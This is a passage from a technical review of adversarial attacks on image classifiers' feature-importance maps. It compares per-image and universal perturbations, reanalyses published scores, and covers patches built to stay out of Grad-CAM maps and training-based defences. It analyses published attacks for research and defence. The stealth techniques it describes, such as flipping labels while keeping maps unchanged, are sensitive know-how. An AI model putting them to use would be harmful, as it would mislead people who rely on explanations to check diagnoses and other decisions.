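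Gradient attacks are most practical when a service runs a public model unchanged, because attackers can compute the perturbation on their own copy. Babadi and Karimipour call X-Shift a "grey-box" attack, but it needs the model's gradients, which are available because CLIP's weights are public. Against a private model, the attacker would have to compute the perturbation on a substitute and hope it transfers. In Babadi and Karimipour's tests, perturbations made on the CLIP model ViT-B/32 left about 73% of the top patches in place on that model, 74% on ViT-B/16 and 77% on ViT-L/14. Perturbations made on ViT-L/14 transferred less well, leaving 92% in place on ViT-B/32.

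## The direct comparison of per-image and universal attacks

A fair comparison between per-image and universal attacks has to use the same networks, images, maps and budget for both. Oskouie and Farnia ran such an experiment, which remains the main evidence on how much weaker an attack is when it uses one perturbation for every image.

They trained VGG-16 and MobileNet on each of two image datasets, Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On a third, MNIST, they trained a MobileNet and two much smaller networks with two layers each. One of these is a convolutional network (CNN), which scans the image with small filters, and the other is a fully connected network (FCN), in which every unit in the first layer receives every pixel. They attacked both the simple gradient and integrated gradients on each of the seven networks, which makes 14 comparisons.

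Each comparison includes the following perturbations, all with the same norm:

- random Gaussian noise, drawn either afresh for each image or once for all images
- per-image PGD and per-image FGM, both aimed at the map
- three UPIs, computed with UPI-Grad and two versions of UPI-PCA
- a UAP, aimed at the label

PGD ran for 150 steps with a step size of 0.5. The results are average dissimilarity scores over the test images. Per-image attacks are computed on each test image, while a UPI is computed from training images, so the gap between them includes any effectiveness the UPI loses on new images. The random attacks ran ten times. For the other attacks, the paper gives one average and no measure of spread.

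### How large the perturbations were

The budget was ε = 1000/256 for Tiny-ImageNet and 100/256 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Oskouie and Farnia don't name the norm or the pixel scale, but they most likely used an L2 norm on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, an L∞ budget of 1000/256, or 3.91, would be almost four times the whole brightness range. On a scale from 0 to 255, an L∞ budget would make sense for Tiny-ImageNet, but the CIFAR-10 budget would be 0.39 of a grey level, which disappears when an image file rounds brightness to whole numbers.

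Under the L2 reading, a perturbation that uses its whole budget changes each of the image's $d$ values by a root-mean-square average of $256\,\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$ grey levels:

| Images | ε | Size | Values, $d$ | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.91 | 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 9.0 grey levels |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.39 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 1.8 grey levels |
| MNIST | 0.39 | 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 3.6 grey levels |

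These figures would be smaller if the networks took standardised inputs and ε was in standardised units. For example, if the standard deviation was a quarter of the brightness range, they would fall to a quarter of their size.

*Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (Ning, Dai and colleagues, 2024) allowed fairly large perturbations on Tiny-ImageNet. Their L2 norm could reach 2,000 on colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, which is an average change of about 5.2 grey levels.

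Oskouie and Farnia chose a smaller budget for CIFAR-10 and MNIST because those images have a lower resolution. A CIFAR-10 image has a quarter as many values as a Tiny-ImageNet image, so halving ε would have kept the average change per value the same, but they divided it by ten. The attacks on CIFAR-10 were therefore five times weaker per pixel, which partly explains the lower scores. For this reason, the scores can't be used to compare how fragile the maps are on the two datasets.

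### Scores on VGG-16 and MobileNet

The next table gives the dissimilarity scores for the larger networks. Where the two kinds of random noise have different scores, the per-image score comes first. The UPI-PCA column gives the score for the better of that method's two versions.

| Map | Images, network | Noise | PGD | FGM | UPI-Grad | UPI-PCA | UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.407 | 0.777 | 0.772 | 0.598 | 0.550 | 0.540 |
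| | Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.664 / 0.665 | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.719 | 0.681 | 0.699 |
| | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.275 / 0.274 | 0.590 | 0.573 | 0.439 | 0.350 | 0.372 |
| | CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.482 / 0.485 | 0.710 | 0.705 | 0.641 | 0.553 | 0.587 |
| | MNIST, MobileNet | 0.342 | 0.566 | 0.549 | 0.441 | 0.428 | 0.379 |
| Integrated gradients | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.278 / 0.277 | 0.749 | 0.734 | 0.531 | 0.434 | 0.408 |
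| | Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.528 | 0.754 | 0.728 | 0.676 | 0.578 | 0.581 |
| | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.201 / 0.199 | 0.560 | 0.531 | 0.287 | 0.271 | 0.280 |
| | CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.312 / 0.311 | 0.652 | 0.618 | 0.541 | 0.490 | 0.412 |
| | MNIST, MobileNet | 0.240 / 0.241 | 0.510 | 0.476 | 0.385 | 0.321 | 0.272 |

In all ten rows, PGD scored highest, followed by FGM, which takes only one gradient step on each image, and then UPI-Grad, the best universal perturbation.

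UPI-Grad also beat both versions of UPI-PCA in every row. Oskouie and Farnia designed UPI-PCA to avoid the local maxima that might trap UPI-Grad, but on these networks the approximations in UPI-PCA apparently hurt performance more than the local maxima did. On MobileNet with Tiny-ImageNet and simple gradients, the weaker version of UPI-PCA scored 0.668, compared with 0.665 for noise.

Integrated gradients gave lower scores than the simple gradient under every attack in the table, but the difference was much smaller for PGD than for noise. On VGG-16 with Tiny-ImageNet, switching from the simple gradient to integrated gradients lowered the score by 0.129 for noise, 0.067 for UPI-Grad, and only 0.028 for PGD. A user who tests maps with random noise could therefore greatly overestimate how well integrated gradients protect against an attacker.

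### One step against 150

PGD's lead over FGM ranged from 0.005 to 0.034 on these networks. FGM produced 87% to 99% as much change beyond the random baseline as PGD did, using one gradient per image instead of 150. The smallest leads may be due to chance, since the two kinds of noise should have the same expected score, yet their reported averages differ by up to 0.003 even after ten runs each.

It is hard to draw a general lesson about FGM from this, because Oskouie and Farnia give no procedure for it, and neither the November 2022 version of their paper nor the April 2024 revision links to code. They also don't mention replacing ReLU with a smooth function, although an attack on the simple gradient normally needs this.

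The step size may also have kept PGD from pulling further ahead. The PGD of Ghorbani and colleagues moves every pixel value by the same amount. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving 12,288 values by 0.5 each makes a step with an L2 norm of

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{12{,}288} \approx 55,$$

which is 14 times the Tiny-ImageNet budget. After the projection, the earlier perturbation would make up only about 7% as much of the result as the newest step. PGD would then be little more than FGM repeated 150 times, each time from a new starting point, and could not make the small corrections that usually justify its cost.

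If Oskouie and Farnia instead rescaled each gradient to length 1, each step would have length 0.5. That is reasonable for Tiny-ImageNet, where it is about an eighth of the budget, but it is longer than the entire budget for CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Smaller steps might have widened PGD's lead over FGM, so the near-tie is weak evidence that a single step is usually enough.

### Subtracting the effect of noise

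Oskouie and Farnia describe UPIs as "often a little weaker" than per-image perturbations, and the raw scores seem to support this. On MobileNet with Tiny-ImageNet and simple gradients, UPI-Grad reached 92% of PGD's score, but noise reached 85%, so most of the score doesn't measure the quality of either attack.

A better comparison asks how much each attack adds to the change that noise of the same size would have caused anyway. Call this amount the excess. For VGG-16 with Tiny-ImageNet and simple gradients, UPI-Grad's share of PGD's excess is

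$$\frac{0.598 - 0.407}{0.777 - 0.407} = \frac{0.191}{0.370} \approx 52\%$$

The table gives the same calculation for the other rows, with per-image noise as the baseline for PGD and universal noise for the universal attacks.

| Map | Images, network | UPI-Grad's raw score as a share of PGD's | UPI-Grad's share of PGD's excess | UAP's share of PGD's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 77% | 52% | 36% |
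| | Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNet | 92% | 45% | 29% |
| | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 74% | 52% | 31% |
| | CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 90% | 68% | 45% |
| | MNIST, MobileNet | 78% | 44% | 17% |
| Integrated gradients | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 71% | 54% | 28% |
| | Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNet | 90% | 65% | 23% |
| | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 51% | 25% | 23% |
| | CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 83% | 68% | 30% |
| | MNIST, MobileNet | 75% | 53% | 11% |

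UPI-Grad's share ranges from 25% to 68% and averages about 53%. By this measure, "about half as strong" describes the universal attack more accurately than "often a little weaker."

One could also square the average scores before subtracting, since under the earlier linear approximation the attacks raise the *squared* distance between maps. UPI-Grad's share then ranges from 16% to 65%, and is lower in every row than with simple subtraction.

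The raw scores still matter to someone who reads the maps, because a map that has changed by 0.719 is equally misleading whether an attacker or random noise caused the change. The adjustment measures how much the attacker gained from the optimisation. For simple gradients on MobileNet with Tiny-ImageNet, neither attack gained much. PGD's excess there was only 0.119, compared with 0.370 on VGG-16.

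### How far label attacks change maps

The UAP was not designed to change the maps, but it changed them more than noise did in all 14 comparisons. On VGG-16 with Tiny-ImageNet and simple gradients, it scored 0.540, not far below UPI-Grad's 0.598. UPI-Grad always scored higher than the UAP, but in five of the ten rows above, the UAP beat both versions of UPI-PCA, which were designed to change the maps.

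One reason could be that the UAP flips labels. Oskouie and Farnia don't report how often it does, so it's unclear from their results how much of its score comes from flipped labels.

Ning and colleagues measured label flips and map changes together. They added ordinary UAPs, computed with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method, to images from three collections and compared three kinds of map before and after. CAM is the class activation map that Gu and colleagues attacked, and RTS trains a second network to draw the map. After turning each map into a set of highlighted pixels, they computed the IoU of the two sets. These are the results for DenseNet-121:

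| Images | Labels changed | IoU, CAM | IoU, Grad-CAM | IoU, RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Children's chest X-rays, pneumonia or normal | 75% | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Intel image collection, six classes | 47% | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The feature-importance maps clearly changed, and the RTS maps changed least. The number of flipped labels doesn't predict the size of the change well. The UAP flipped far fewer labels on the Intel images than on the X-rays, but the CAM maps changed by a similar amount on both, and the RTS maps changed more on the Intel images. Without a noise baseline, the IoU scores can't show how much of the change was specific to the attack.

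The same study includes a per-image PGD attack on labels. It flipped every label on ImageNet, but the Grad-CAM maps of DenseNet-121 kept an IoU of 0.57, compared with 0.36 under the UAP, so the universal attack seems to have changed the maps more. The rule that the best per-image attack is at least as strong still holds, because it applies to attacks that maximise the change in the map, and these attacks maximised classification errors. Ning and colleagues don't state the PGD budget. The other distance they report is 34.54 for PGD but 0.21 for the UAP, so they must have scaled the maps differently in the two tests. The IoU scores may not be comparable either.

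### Two-layer networks on MNIST

Oskouie and Farnia add that in some cases UPIs did as well as per-image attacks. Those cases all come from the two small MNIST networks:

| Network, map | Noise | PGD | FGM | UPI-PCA-PGD | UPI-PCA-FGM | UPI-Grad | UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, simple gradient | 1.012 / 1.006 | 1.024 | 0.911 | 1.501 | 1.275 | 1.045 | 1.042 |
| CNN, integrated gradients | 0.798 / 0.794 | 0.828 | 0.768 | 0.849 | 0.851 | 0.835 | 0.824 |
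| FCN, simple gradient | 0.085 / 0.079 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.308 | 0.358 | 0.242 | 0.185 |
| FCN, integrated gradients | 0.028 / 0.026 | 0.246 | 0.228 | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.063 |

On the CNN with simple gradients, one UPI beat PGD by so much that PGD must have missed much better perturbations. The best possible per-image average is at least 1.501, which is 0.489 above per-image noise. PGD's average was only 0.012 above noise, so it achieved at most 2.5% of the possible gain over noise. FGM did worse than random noise on this network for both kinds of map.

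The score of 1.501 exceeds the 1.41 of two equally strong maps with no overlap, so the UPI must have done more than move the importance to other pixels. It either concentrated the importance on fewer pixels, which raises the L2 norm of an L1-normalised map, or reversed the sign of some pixels' importance scores.

Noise alone scored about 1.0 on the CNN, so the typical change was as large as the original map. Both per-image attacks may have failed because a gradient computed at one point is a poor guide when the map changes this much over such a short distance. The black background of MNIST digits could contribute to this sensitivity. Over a uniformly black area, every position of a CNN filter receives the same input, so if that input lies close to the kink in ReLU, a faint perturbation can switch many units on or off at once. Oskouie and Farnia do not explain the failure, and the explanation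 given here is untested.

Noise hardly changed the maps of the fully connected network (FCN), and PGD scored about four times the noise level on simple gradients and nine times on integrated gradients. FGM and one UPI again narrowly beat PGD on the simple gradient. The explanation for the CNN doesn't apply here, because the FCN has no filters to repeat across a black background.

These results are stronger evidence that the per-image searches were weak than that universal attacks are strong. They also cast some doubt on the other rows, because if PGD missed perturbations this badly on a two-layer network, it may also have fallen short on VGG-16 and MobileNet, where no universal perturbation happened to reveal the problem. The true gap between the two kinds of attack would then be larger than the measured one, unless UPI-Grad fell short by as much.

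### Changed labels

An appendix to the paper reports how many predicted labels each attack on the maps changed. Noise flipped less than 4% of the labels on every network. PGD flipped far more labels than UPI-Grad did on the larger networks:

| Map | Images, network | Labels changed by PGD | Labels changed by UPI-Grad | Score needed on relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 76.58% | 5.32% | 0.83 |
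| | Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNet | 92.64% | 10.27% | 0.79 |
| | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 34.11% | 2.54% | 0.88 |
| | CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 30.28% | 4.78% | 0.87 |
| | MNIST, MobileNet | 5.46% | 0.79% | 2.73 |
| Integrated gradients | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 60.33% | 7.41% | 0.89 |
| | Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNet | 47.72% | 20.48% | 0.84 |
| | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 25.19% | 5.61% | 1.37 |
| | CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 36.28% | 5.62% | 0.85 |
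| | MNIST, MobileNet | 5.85% | 0.77% | 2.52 |

Oskouie and Farnia say that raising these rates was not their goal, and that UPIs change the maps considerably while flipping few labels. But PGD didn't have to keep the original label either, so some of its lead may come from maps that explain a different class. This is an inference from the two tables, because the paper doesn't give separate scores for images that kept their label.

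The last column tests how far this could go. Suppose PGD had no advantage at all on images that kept their label, so that those images averaged the same score as UPI-Grad. The relabelled images would then have to make up the whole lead. For VGG-16 with Tiny-ImageNet and simple gradients, their average score $s$ would satisfy

$$0.7658\,s + 0.2342 \times 0.598 = 0.777,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.83$. That isn't a demanding figure, since it is far below the 1.41 of unrelated maps. In seven of the ten rows the required score lies between 0.79 and 0.89, so changed labels could in principle explain PGD's entire lead.

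Whether they do depends on how much the maps for two classes differ on the same image, which nobody has measured for these networks. Selvaraju and colleagues saw that gradient pictures for different classes were similar, which suggests that the difference is smaller than the column allows. PGD's advantage would probably shrink under a label constraint, but it is unlikely to disappear, because Ghorbani and colleagues disturbed maps without changing any label.

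MobileNet on MNIST comes closest to a fair test. PGD flipped fewer than 6% of the labels there, so the relabelled images would need average scores above 2.5 to explain its lead. An image can only score that high if its new map has an L2 norm at least 1.5 times that of the original, with most of its importance scores reversed in sign. PGD's lead on this network must therefore come mainly from images that kept their label. UPI-Grad's share of the excess was 44% for simple gradients and 53% for integrated gradients, similar to the other rows. MNIST images are simple digits, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

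Changed labels are also unlikely to explain the whole lead on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 and integrated gradients. For that, the relabelled images would need an average of 1.37, so their maps would have to be almost unrelated to the originals. UPI-Grad had its worst result in this row, with 25% of PGD's excess.

The appendix has no label-flip rates for per-image FGM. If FGM flipped far fewer labels than PGD while scoring nearly as high, it would be the more impressive attack on the feature-importance maps and a better benchmark for the UPIs.

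An attacker who wants to mislead a user without raising suspicion has a reason to prefer the UPI. On VGG-16, UPI-Grad left about 95% of labels unchanged and still changed the maps almost 50% more than noise did. The dissimilarity score does not account for whether labels stay the same.

### Transfer between networks

Oskouie and Farnia also studied whether UPIs transfer. They report that UPI-PCA generalises better than UPI-Grad, and that UPIs computed for integrated gradients correlate strongly with those computed for the simple gradient. Both findings are based on cross-correlations, which measure how similar two perturbations' patterns are. Oskouie and Farnia don't report the score that a UPI from VGG-16 achieves on MobileNet, or the reverse.

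Similar perturbation patterns for two networks suggest that an attack will transfer between them, but don't establish it. If the best perturbations for the two networks have a cosine similarity of 0.3, only 9% of the first one's squared length lies along the best direction for the second network. At that similarity, the attack will transfer badly if the second network's maps are fragile in just that one direction, but if they are fragile in hundreds of directions, the other 91% may do nearly as much damage.

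The correlation between the two kinds of map is more useful, because both UPIs come from the same network. It suggests that an attacker may not need to know which map the user will see. Wang and colleagues showed this more directly for per-image attacks.

The perturbations have visible structure, unlike random noise. Some of the UAPs for MNIST resemble digits, which makes sense for a perturbation that pushes many images towards the same wrong label.

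### Later work

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated this experiment or compared how the two kinds of attack change maps while keeping the labels fixed. *eXIAA* attacks one image at a time. *SingleADV* (2024) computes a universal perturbation, but uses it to make a model confuse one category of object with another. Ning and colleagues have per-image and universal versions of their attack, but they aim to change the label and keep the map the same, which is the reverse of a UPI's purpose. *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability* (2024) notes that the field has no established benchmark for attacks on explanations, which helps explain why results from different papers are hard to combine.

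A label-matched comparison could use Ghorbani and colleagues' per-image algorithm, which already preserves the label. Rerunning the old attacks and keeping only the images whose labels didn't change would not be enough. On MobileNet with Tiny-ImageNet, that would leave about 7% of the images, probably those with predictions that are hardest to change, and their maps might be unusually stable too.

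The universal attack would need a label constraint of its own, such as a penalty on changes in the class scores. In 2023 Oskouie worked with Farnia and Moosavi-Dezfooli on a UPI that would leave the classifier's decisions unchanged, but they don't appear to have published any results.

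## Universal attacks that change the label and control the map

A UPI is designed to change the map and usually leaves the label unchanged. Some attackers want the reverse, a wrong label with a map that shows no sign of tampering. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from a healthy patient's chest X-ray, with a map that seems to support the diagnosis.

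Such an attack matters wherever people use maps to check labels. Ning and colleagues suggested using maps to detect ordinary UAPs, because these UAPs changed the maps so much in their tests. An attacker who expects such a check has to control the map as well as the label.

The results of these attacks can't be compared directly with a UPI's dissimilarity score. A higher score means a more successful UPI, but an attacker who wants to preserve the map aims for zero. Measuring success also takes two numbers, one for the label and one for the map. The rule that an ideal per-image attack is never weaker than a universal one therefore applies only to the combined goal. A per-image attack can do better on labels and worse on maps than a universal one if the attacker gave the map less weight.

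### Whether a new label can keep an old map

For integrated gradients, changing the label partly conflicts with controlling the map. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) proves a bound that also follows directly from completeness, the property that relates the sum of the unnormalised scores to the output. If an attack raises an output from 0.1 to 0.9, the scores for that output must change by at least 0.8 in total, so the map can't stay exactly the same.

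The bound still leaves the attacker considerable freedom. L1 normalisation hides a change in the total. Once the label flips, the user sees the map for a different class, and the bound does not cover the difference between two classes' maps.

The per-image attack in the same paper, a form of PGD, pushed ImageNet photographs towards randomly chosen classes on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. It reached the chosen class in 96% to 100% of cases, and the average IoU between the old and new maps was above 0.5 for all four types of map. The attack could also produce maps with a bright shape at a random position, again with almost no loss of success in changing the labels. The simple gradient was the hardest map to control.

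Control of one map did not transfer to others. When the attack preserved the simple gradient on ResNet-50, the CAM map changed by an average of 0.24 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary PGD attack on the label, which did not target the maps, changed it by 0.22. Wang and colleagues had found that damage to one type of map does transfer to another. The difference makes sense because there are many more ways to damage a map than to leave it unchanged.

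### Patches that Grad-CAM does not highlight

*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018; published at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2019) used visible patches instead of faint perturbations. Each patch is a 64 × 64 pixel square in one corner of a 224 × 224 photograph. The attacker can give those pixels any colour but can't change the rest. The patch must therefore cause the wrong label, so a good map for that label should highlight it.

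They measured this with the patch's share of the map's *energy*. They scaled each Grad-CAM map so that its scores summed to 1, then added up the scores inside the patch. This share is 0% if none of the importance lies on the patch and 100% if all of it does. An evenly spread map gives 8.2%, the patch's share of the image area.

Ordinary patches, designed only to change the label, show up clearly in the map. The next table compares them with patches also designed not to show up there. Each patch was computed for one ImageNet photograph and a randomly chosen target label.

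| Network | Ordinary patch: target reached | Ordinary patch: energy | Hidden patch: target reached | Hidden patch: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 99.98% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 100% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |

Hiding the patch worked on all three networks, at a cost of between 6 and 22 percentage points of success on the label.

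Subramanya and colleagues then attacked GAIN, a version of VGG-19 whose training included object outlines so that its Grad-CAM maps would cover the objects better. They used photographs from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object classes, and tested both per-image patches and 20 universal patches, one targeting each class. The universal figures below are averages over those 20 patches.

| Attack | Aim | Target reached | Energy on the patch |
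|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image | Label only | 94.3% | 37.9% |
| Per-image | Label and map | 94.7% | 3.2% |
| Universal | Label only | 98.8% | 69.6% |
| Universal | Label and map | 93.6% | 0.9% |

The universal attack appeared to reach the target label about one percentage point less often and to hide the patch better. One class accounts for much of the shortfall. The patch for "cow" reached its target in only 34.3% of photographs, while the other 19 patches averaged 96.8%.

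But the two attacks had different tasks. The target for each per-image patch was the class the model scored as least likely for that photograph, which is hard to reach. A universal patch had the same target class for every photograph, and a class such as "person" may already be in many of them. This difference matters, because in the label-only rows the universal patches did 4.4 points better than the per-image ones, which could not happen if both attacks were ideal and had the same task.

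The universal attack's lower energy also doesn't show that universal patches are easier to hide, because that attack gave 9,000 times as much weight to hiding the patch as the per-image attack did. The experiment does show that one patch can both change the label and hide itself from the map on photographs the attacker has never seen.

### Why one patch works on so many photographs

A patch is allowed a much larger perturbation than a UPI. It covers 12,288 colour values and can change each without limit. If the root-mean-square change is 100 grey levels, the L2 norm is about 11,000, more than five times Ning and colleagues' limit for a whole image of the same size.

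A patch also replaces pixels instead of adding to them, so the network's early layers receive the same input from the patched area whatever the photograph shows. The effect of an added perturbation varies more from image to image because the perturbation mixes with each image's own pixels.

The goal for the map is also the same for every image, since the patch only has to keep one corner dark. A UPI has to move importance away from wherever it lies, which differs between images. In terms of the earlier linear model, the best directions for different images are probably much closer together for a patch than for a UPI. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has measured those directions for patches.

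It is less clear whether the patches fool explanations in general. Subramanya and colleagues also tried a method that slides a small black square over the image and records how far the class score falls. On GAIN, the per-image patch's energy under this method dropped from 80.4% to 31.6%. They describe the patch as hidden from this method too, but 31.6% is almost four times what an even map would give, so a careful user would still have reason to check that corner.

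A dark corner might look suspicious, so Subramanya and colleagues made per-image patches that drew importance towards another corner to even out the map. These patches reached their target in 83.5% of cases, and 15.0% of the map's energy fell on the patch, still nearly twice the patch's share of the image area.

The comparison of UPIs with PGD left open how much of a map's change comes only from the change of label. Another of their tests bears on this question. They ran faint per-image attacks with an L∞ budget of 8 and drew the Grad-CAM map for the *original* class before and after each attack. The importance in the two maps overlapped by 77% after an ordinary PGD attack on the label and by 64% after an attack that also targeted the map. Maps can therefore change noticeably even when the class they explain stays fixed, although the test has no noise baseline.

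### The claim that no universal attack existed

Oskouie and Farnia wrote in 2022 that the literature lacked universal attacks on gradient-based interpretation. This is too broad, because the universal patches came four years earlier and targeted Grad-CAM, which uses gradients. The statement does hold for the narrower problem that Oskouie and Farnia studied, which is to change a pixel-level map as much as possible with a faint perturbation of the whole image. A patch is visible, covers only part of the image, and is meant to stay out of Grad-CAM's much coarser map.

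In 2024, Ning and colleagues similarly claimed to be the first to study universal perturbations against a classifier and its explanations together. They cite the patch paper but group it with attacks on single images. By then, another team had also published a universal attack that used a faint perturbation to target both the classifier and its explanations.

### One perturbation for one class of object

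*Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, by the same team (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023), introduced the SingleADV attack. Its perturbation is meant to make the classifier mistake one class of object for another, such as a dog for a goose, while keeping the map similar to the original. It is also meant not to change the labels of images from other classes. The attack is therefore universal only within one class, which is easier to achieve than a single perturbation that works on every image.

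The experiments used three pairs of classes on four networks, with an L∞ budget of 7. The table gives the average percentage of images whose label changed to the target class. MASK is a map of the regions that lower the class score most when replaced with noise.

| Network | CAM | Simple gradient | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 81% | 82% | 76% |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 79% | 74% |
| DenseNet-169 | 74% | 74% | 72% |
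| Inception-V3 | 63% | 68% | 65% |

The overall average was 74%, and individual results ranged from 60% to 87%. Each class had only 50 test images, so a difference of a few points between two results could easily be chance. Changing panda to cat was easiest, at 79% on average, and changing cup to wolf was hardest, at 69%.

SingleADV kept the maps fairly similar for CAM and the simple gradient, with IoU above 0.6 on every network. With a universal attack aimed only at the label, IoU was below 0.3. SingleADV was less successful with MASK. Abdukhamidov and colleagues say this is because even a little noise can alter the result of MASK's optimisation.

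The perturbation was not very selective, since about 33% of images from other classes ended up with a wrong label. Some of those errors may be unrelated to the attack, because the four networks already mislabel between 22% and 29% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The advantage over the label-only attack is also uncertain, because the 2023 version gave that attack's rate as 41.5% and the version published in 2024, *SingleADV*, gives 36%.

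SingleADV has no per-image version to compare it with. The closest substitute is the per-image attack in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, which was tested on two of the same networks and three of the same map types. In those tests, it succeeded 20 to 26 percentage points more often than SingleADV. That gap is only a rough guide, since the per-image attack aimed at random classes and did not have to leave other images unaffected.

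Abdukhamidov and colleagues also tested their perturbations on a scene-recognition app from Google Play. They computed the perturbations on networks they had trained to imitate the app. In a test with 30 images, the perturbations changed about 30% or 50% of the app's labels, depending on which network was used. The app showed no explanations, so this tested only the attack on the label.

### Per-image and universal versions of the same attack

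Ning and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison of universal and per-image attacks. They train a network to generate a "joint universal adversarial perturbation" meant to change labels and preserve maps. The same framework can also produce a separate perturbation for each image.

The universal version changed 76% to 85% of labels on ImageNet, about as many as attacks aimed only at labels. The next table shows the effect of also targeting the map on DenseNet-121, measured as the IoU between the maps before and after the attack. For the joint attack, the table gives the result from the better of two generators.

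| Map | UAP, label only | Generated perturbation, label only | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| RTS | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The joint attack raised the IoU by only 0.04 to 0.06 over the better of the two label-only attacks, so most of the similarity arose without any attempt to preserve the map. The gains were sometimes larger on the other image collections, up to 0.13 on the chest X-rays, but an IoU of 0.5 or 0.6 alone is still weak evidence of how well an attack controls the map.

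The per-image version did better on both measures. These are the results with Grad-CAM on ImageNet, with a range where the two generators differ:

| Network | Version | Labels changed | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Universal | 80% to 84% | 0.49 to 0.54 |
| | Per-image | 100% | 0.65 |
| DenseNet-121 | Universal | 78% | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| | Per-image | 100% | 0.66 |

Using one perturbation for all images, instead of one per image, lowered the success rate for changing labels by 16 to 22 percentage points. This difference is more reliable than the difference in IoU scores, which may not be comparable between the two tests. The paper describes the same objective and the same kind of size limit for both versions, but gives the limit's value only for the universal one.

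The loss is much larger than it seemed for patches, which fits the explanation above, because a faint perturbation has less power and has to preserve a different map for every image. When Ning and colleagues required every image to move to the same chosen class in another test, the IoU for CAM on ResNet-18 fell from 0.65 to 0.53. A shared target label is therefore not enough to make a universal attack easy, and the patches also had a shared target for the map.

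### Work from 2025 and 2026

No universal attack from these two years appears to change labels while preserving maps. A related paper, *IAP* (2025), makes patches that are hard for people to see and reports that the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map typically falls outside them. This is a weaker test than measuring energy, because a patch can hold much of a map's importance without containing its brightest point.

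*Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (AAAI 2026) attacks vision transformers, whose internal attention weights can serve as maps. It changes the label and deliberately corrupts the attention map, so the user sees a wrong answer with a misleading explanation. Babadi and Karimipour's X-Shift, also from 2026, has the opposite aim and works on one image at a time.

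## Experiments on models and maps made harder to attack

A defender can make maps harder to attack by altering either the network or the map's formula. Some researchers train the network so that its maps change less when the image is perturbed, while others average the map over many nearby images. Researchers can also calculate a perturbation size below which no attack can succeed. Only this kind of guarantee covers both per-image and universal attacks.

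### Training on perturbed images

The standard defence for labels is adversarial training, which solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights and $\ell$ its loss on an image $x$ with true label $y$. For each batch of training images, PGD searches for the perturbations that raise the loss most. The training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

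*Robust Attribution Regularization* connects the formula to maps by applying integrated gradients to the loss instead of the class score, with the clean image $x$ as the reference and the perturbed image $x'$ as the input. By completeness, the pixel scores then add up to $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$. Adversarial training therefore minimises the clean loss plus the largest such sum that an attacker can produce.

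A sum can hide large changes, though. If one pixel scores +5 and another −5, the sum is zero even though both pixels affect the loss a great deal. The paper's own objective, IG-NORM, adds up absolute values instead:

$$\ell(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \max_{x'} \lVert \text{IG}(x, x') \rVert_1$$

The penalty in the example is then 10 instead of 0. A variant called IG-SUM-NORM trains on the perturbed loss and adds the absolute values as a second term. In a one-layer network, IG-NORM with $\lambda = 1$ is the same as adversarial training under mild conditions on the loss, because the worst L∞ perturbation raises the loss through every pixel, so the pixels' contributions don't cancel.

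The 2019 experiments used Ghorbani and colleagues' per-image attack, which preserves the label, against integrated gradients maps. The table gives each network's accuracy on clean images, followed by the top-$k$ overlap after the attack, where $k$ was 1,000 for Flower and 100 for the other datasets. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-SUM-NORM |
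|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% / 46.6% | 98.4% / 62.6% | 98.3% / 72.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.9% / 39.0% | 85.7% / 46.1% | 85.4% / 72.1% |
| GTSRB | 98.6% / 54.2% | 97.6% / 68.9% | 95.7% / 74.0% |
| Flower | 86.8% / 8.1% | 83.8% / 55.9% | 82.4% / 66.3% |

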